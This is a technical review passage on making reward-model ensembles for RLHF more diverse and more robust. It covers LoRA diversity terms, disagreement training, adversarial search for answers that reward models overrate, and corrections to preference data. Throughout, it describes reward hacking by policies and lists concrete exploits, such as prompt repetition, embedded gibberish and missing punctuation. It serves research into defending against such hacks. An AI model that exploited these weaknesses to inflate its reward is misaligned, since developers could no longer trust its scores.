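
Many lightweight ensembles use LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices to each pretrained weight matrix W₀, giving W = W₀ + BA. The matrix A projects a layer's input onto a few directions, and B maps the result back to full size. Each member has its own A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so no member initially changes the base.

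Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. They suspected that the members were too similar because each learned only a small update to the same weights. To make the members differ, they stacked the members' LoRA A matrices into one tall matrix and added a training term that favors many independent rows. If all members used the same directions, the stacked matrix would have no more independent rows than a single A.

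The number of independent rows, called the rank, is hard to optimize directly. Zhai and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along each of its main directions. Dividing by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, stops the term from growing merely because the weights grow. Training then maximizes

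Σ log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ·‖A‖\*/‖A‖_F,

where r̄ is the members' mean score, A is now the stacked matrix, and λ sets the weight of the diversity term. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is (√(1+c) + √(1−c))/√2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the rows. It equals 1 for identical rows, 1.37 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at a right angle.

The table compares five-member ensembles with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy.

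| Base and method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, single model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT, ordinary LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B, single model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term helped slightly with Llama and not at all with OPT, a much smaller model. The calibration errors are also strangely large, since by the usual definition a model that was right 70% of the time and always completely certain would have an error of only 0.30. This makes a change of 0.01 hard to interpret.

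The clearer difference appeared during reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. Disagreement in the ordinary ensemble rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. After that, it no longer separated good answers from those of overoptimized policies, which had divergences between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually throughout.

Policies trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized significantly. Overoptimization disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for the standard deviation of the members' scores. They did not report results for a policy trained with the same penalty on an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so the penalty may account for most of the improvement. The test was also favourable because the reference evaluator had labelled the preference data, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

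Another reason to doubt that the nuclear norm did much is that the members' A matrices start out nearly as diverse as this measure allows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B, are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. The nuclear norm term can keep training from making the matrices more alike, but it can hardly make them more diverse.

Different weights also don't always produce different scores. Doubling A and halving B leaves a member's update unchanged, and if B is zero, A has no effect. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested this and found that, in its ensembles, greater differences between members' parameters led to greater differences in their predictions. The best amount of diversity was a compromise, because pushing members apart also affected their accuracy.

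LoRA ensemble members may need to share even more training to work well. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that LoRA alone performed poorly because the base model had never learned to predict rewards. The remedy was to fine-tune the base on part of the preference data first, then train the ensemble from that model.

Other methods preserve random differences between scoring layers. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) puts 20 scoring layers on one base and adds the output of a different random network to each, so that training on the same data does not make them all converge on the same function. *RewardUQ* penalizes the squared distance between each layer's weights and their random starting values. In the linear account of fine-tuning, this penalty preserves the part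 of the starting weights that the data do not determine, which is where useful disagreement should lie. But all the layers receive the same hidden state, so they cannot disagree about anything it does not represent. *RewardUQ* also found that the choice and size of the base affected performance more than the other design choices tested, and that a base already tuned for reward modelling was usually better than a generic one.

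### Rewarding different predictions

A more direct approach is to compare the members' predictions on unlabelled examples. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one classifier normally and then a second one that must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For a choice between two options, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to the first option. The second model minimizes its ordinary loss plus a multiple of

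−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

averaged over the unlabelled examples. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would choose differently if each sampled from its own prediction. If p₁ is 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when p₂ is also 90%, 0.69 when p₂ is 50%, and 0.20 when p₂ is 10%.

A theorem in the paper covers a case much like the example of length and substance, in which two features predict the label equally well in the training data and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from the training data, the best second model uses only the other feature. If reward models were trained this way, the first could fit the preference data by preferring longer answers, and the second would then have to choose the more substantial answer whenever it was the shorter one.

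The experiments used images. In two of the tasks below, a handwritten digit and a second picture predicted the label equally well in training, but only the second picture predicted it in the test. The third task was to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the training data. The figures are for whichever of the two models had the higher validation accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unlabelled data like the test | Other unlabelled data |
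|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the vehicle task, most of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. Unlabelled data can also create a new shortcut. If the second model can easily tell the unlabelled examples from the training data, it can copy the first model's answers on the training data and reverse them elsewhere, without learning another feature.

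Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 90% on photographs of unfamiliar objects, whereas ensembles trained to disagree mostly stayed below 70%. The ensembles trained to disagree were only slightly less accurate on familiar objects (91.2% against 92%). Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, and disagreement training on suitable unlabelled data may partly correct this.

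Opposite predictions can still depend on the same feature. If one reward model always prefers the longer answer and another the shorter, they disagree completely but both judge only length. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore make predictions statistically independent instead of opposite. They put several classification layers on one network and minimize the mutual information between each pair's predictions on unlabelled data,

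KL(p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)·p(ŷ₂)).

Mutual information compares how often each combination of two layers' predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the predictions were independent. If each layer chooses the first of two options half the time, the mutual information is log 2 when the layers always agree or always disagree, and zero when their predictions are independent. An optional term prevents the trivial solution in which a layer gives every unlabelled example the same label.

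The next step is to label the few examples on which the layers disagree most and keep the most accurate layer. In one test, the training images showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. This method reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave 36.0%, so the labels helped little unless the members had already learned different features.

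For reward models, the unlabelled data could be pairs of answers from a partly optimized policy, which are easy to produce in large numbers. But the policy's answers change during training, so the ensemble members would probably have to keep training on new pairs.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without a separate unlabelled set. Their method makes members disagree on difficult training examples, and weights each example by

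(ensemble's loss on the example)/(average loss in the batch)².

Suppose an example's loss is twice the batch average. Its weight is 1 early in training, when the average is 2, but 4 later, when the average has fallen to 0.5. Disagreement thus matters more once the ensemble's losses better indicate which examples are difficult. Each step compares one random pair of members to save computation.

The setting that best detected unfamiliar categories of image came close to the ideal of members agreeing on what is known and disagreeing elsewhere. Five members gave on average 1.36 different predictions for an ordinary ImageNet photograph, but more than four for photographs from two other collections. A standard ensemble gave 1.05 for ImageNet and 1.23 for one of those collections. The setting that best detected blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs was less selective, because all five members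 gave different predictions even for ordinary photographs.

The approach may work less well for preference data. A comparison can have a high loss because annotators disagree about it, and making ensemble members disagree on it would only reproduce the annotators' disagreement. An undiscovered reward hack may also not appear in the training comparisons.

None of the three papers tested reward models, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained reward models with these losses.

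### What forced disagreement costs

Rewarding disagreement can make members less accurate. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers using four diversity terms. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones and made no significant difference to another 29%. Accuracy on modified or unfamiliar images followed the same trend.

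Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident about most examples. If all members assign 99% probability to the correct answer, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident in it. A diversity term affects correct predictions as well as wrong ones, because no one can know during training which predictions will be wrong on new data.

Reward models may suffer less from this. Abe and colleagues found that even large networks could benefit from diversity when predicting an unbounded number, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Discouraging confident predictions also reduced the harm. Reward models have unbounded scores, and noise in human preferences keeps many of their predicted probabilities well below 100%. But they are trained with a classification loss, so it is unclear which result applies.

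Abe and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 ensembles of independently trained networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly when members were equally accurate, but using stronger members helped much more, even though their predictions were more similar. A diverse ensemble of weak reward models is therefore likely to be less accurate than a uniform ensemble of strong ones, at least on ordinary answers.

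Training members together to minimize the error of their combined prediction can make an ensemble less accurate than training each member separately, even though the combined prediction is what the ensemble will use. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together. Separate training was also more accurate with all seven of the other architectures tested.

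To explain this, they write the loss as

average loss of the members − β·diversity,

where diversity is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. Setting β = 0 trains members separately, and β = 1 minimizes the ensemble's loss. With β = 1, members can shift their predictions in opposite directions, which increases measured diversity but leaves the average unchanged. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. On four regression datasets, removing each member's constant offset eliminated about half of the apparent diversity of jointly trained ensembles. Above β = 1, the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the members more and more wrong.

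Reward models are especially prone to the simplest version of this because the preference loss ignores any constant added to a member's scores. A diversity term should therefore use predicted preferences or the difference between two answers' scores, or training should centre each member's scores, as Melikidze and colleagues do.

Zhai and colleagues' published formula has a related weakness, because it fits the members' mean score to the preference data. If one member scores the better answer 10 points above the worse one and another scores it 8 points below, the mean puts it 1 point ahead, and the loss is the same as if both members had put it 1 point ahead. Some of the disagreement they measured could therefore come from members that compensate for one another's mistakes. Fitting each member to the data separately would avoid this.

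Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar result with language models, where the copies' higher loss cancelled nearly all the benefit of rewarding disagreement. However, all these studies measured errors on fixed test data, not protection against reward hacks.

### Searching for answers that one model overrates

Instead of waiting for the policy to find a reward hack, developers can search for hacks in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy whose only purpose is to write answers that a target reward model overrates. Its reward is

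r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is a second reward model's score, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward applies only if r₁ exceeds the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy receives a much lower reward.

The weight λ is needed because two models can agree that an answer is good but give it different scores. Suppose one answer scores 3 and 1, and another scores 0.5 and −1.5. The difference is 2 in both cases, but the second model rates only the second answer as bad. With λ = 10, the rewards (the first score minus λ times the second) are −7 and 15.5, so the search strongly favours the second answer. In an experiment with equal weights, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

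After the search, Bukharin and colleagues keep only answers with unusually high disagreement. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as better. No person checks these labels. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch on all of it. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

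The first test used two reward models with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base and different data orders. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference evaluator. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average while the evaluator scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Every attack on the test prompts succeeded, while 1.3% of answers from a policy trained too long against the target met the same criterion. Even reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore have individual errors that an adversarial search can find.

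The team also attacked three leading public reward models and took the second score from a reward model with a different training history. Four people judged 50 attacks on each of the three.

| Target | Attacks that people confirmed | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | Contains gibberish in the middle of a long text |
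| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | Lacks punctuation |

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on the others. But the search selected answers that a second reward model scored poorly, so this result does not show that the models share few weaknesses. The table also suggests that some of the automatic labels would be wrong, since people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on two of the models.

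Policies trained against the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. In the tests with a reference evaluator, the method did at least as well as taking an ensemble's mean score or subtracting its standard deviation. It used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

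The same experiments help explain why disagreement is only sometimes a good warning. Its correlation with the evaluator's score was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacks. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer, while small differences in disagreement are weak evidence of quality. Disagreement is therefore better suited to finding training examples than to penalizing every answer in proportion to its uncertainty.

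Errors that both reward models make remain out of reach, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that an answer has quality q, a shared error c and individual errors e₁ and e₂. The search's reward is then

(1 − λ)(q + c) + e₁ − λe₂.

With λ = 10, each additional point of shared overrating lowers this reward by 9 points, so the search tends not to find answers that both models overrate, and those errors remain after retraining. If retraining mainly removes errors specific to one model, the remaining errors of an ensemble trained this way could even become more correlated. Using a second reward model with a different base would leave fewer shared errors.

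### Changing what the preference data reward

When every member has learned the same bias from the data, correcting the data can remove it from all of them. In the example with two weights, a few answers in which length and substance did not go together were enough to remove the bias.

*RRM* (2024) tries to create such comparisons automatically. It distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt, such as whether an answer addresses the question, from artefacts that do not, such as length. The method adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and a random answer to some other prompt. The off-topic answer can be just as long and well formatted, so length and formatting no longer predict which answer wins. In the two-weight model, an off-topic answer would separate length from substance because it has only length.

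Real networks have an easier option, which is to learn to recognize off-topic answers while still preferring the longer of two relevant ones. *RRM* nevertheless reports better accuracy on test comparisons and better policies. Bukharin and colleagues also found its method a strong alternative to ordinary training, although training on their own adversarial answers was more stable. Their reward models already scored the random off-topic answers correctly, which suggests that an example can be useful in training even if it doesn't fool the reward model. The two methods can be combined, since *RRM* adds random comparisons and the adversarial method adds comparisons aimed at known mistakes.

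*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, which makes more precise changes. A language model first identifies the attributes that should determine quality for a given task, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, which produces pairs with a known winner. Other pairs differ only in irrelevant features and train the reward model to ignore them.

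In the two-weight model, two answers with (length, substance) values of (3, 2) and (1, 2) should get the same score because their substance is equal. Their scores differ by 2w₁, and training this difference towards zero removes the weight on length. A pair such as (2, 2) and (2, 1), where only substance differs, teaches the model to keep a positive weight on substance. Together, the two pairs determine how the model should weight length and substance, which the original data did not, whichever base the reward model started from.

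But the rewriting model becomes a new source of shared error. If it treats confidence as a sign of accuracy, it may add confidence whenever it rewrites an answer to be more accurate, and every ensemble member would learn from the same flawed pairs. Using rewriting models from several families might reduce this risk, and having people check a sample of the pairs would help measure it.

Matched pairs can also correct a finished reward model without further training. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hack, each with a good answer and a version that uses the hack. From a small set of such pairs, the method finds several directions in the network's internal representation that distinguish hacked answers from good ones. It then removes the part of the scoring weights w that lies along these directions. Fein and colleagues similarly removed the influence of individual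 features, whereas *HARVE* treats hacks as combinations of several directions.

In tests on eight reward models, this edit made them more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved their general ability. It works on errors that a whole ensemble shares because it does not depend on disagreement between members. However, someone must first recognize a hack and supply examples of it.
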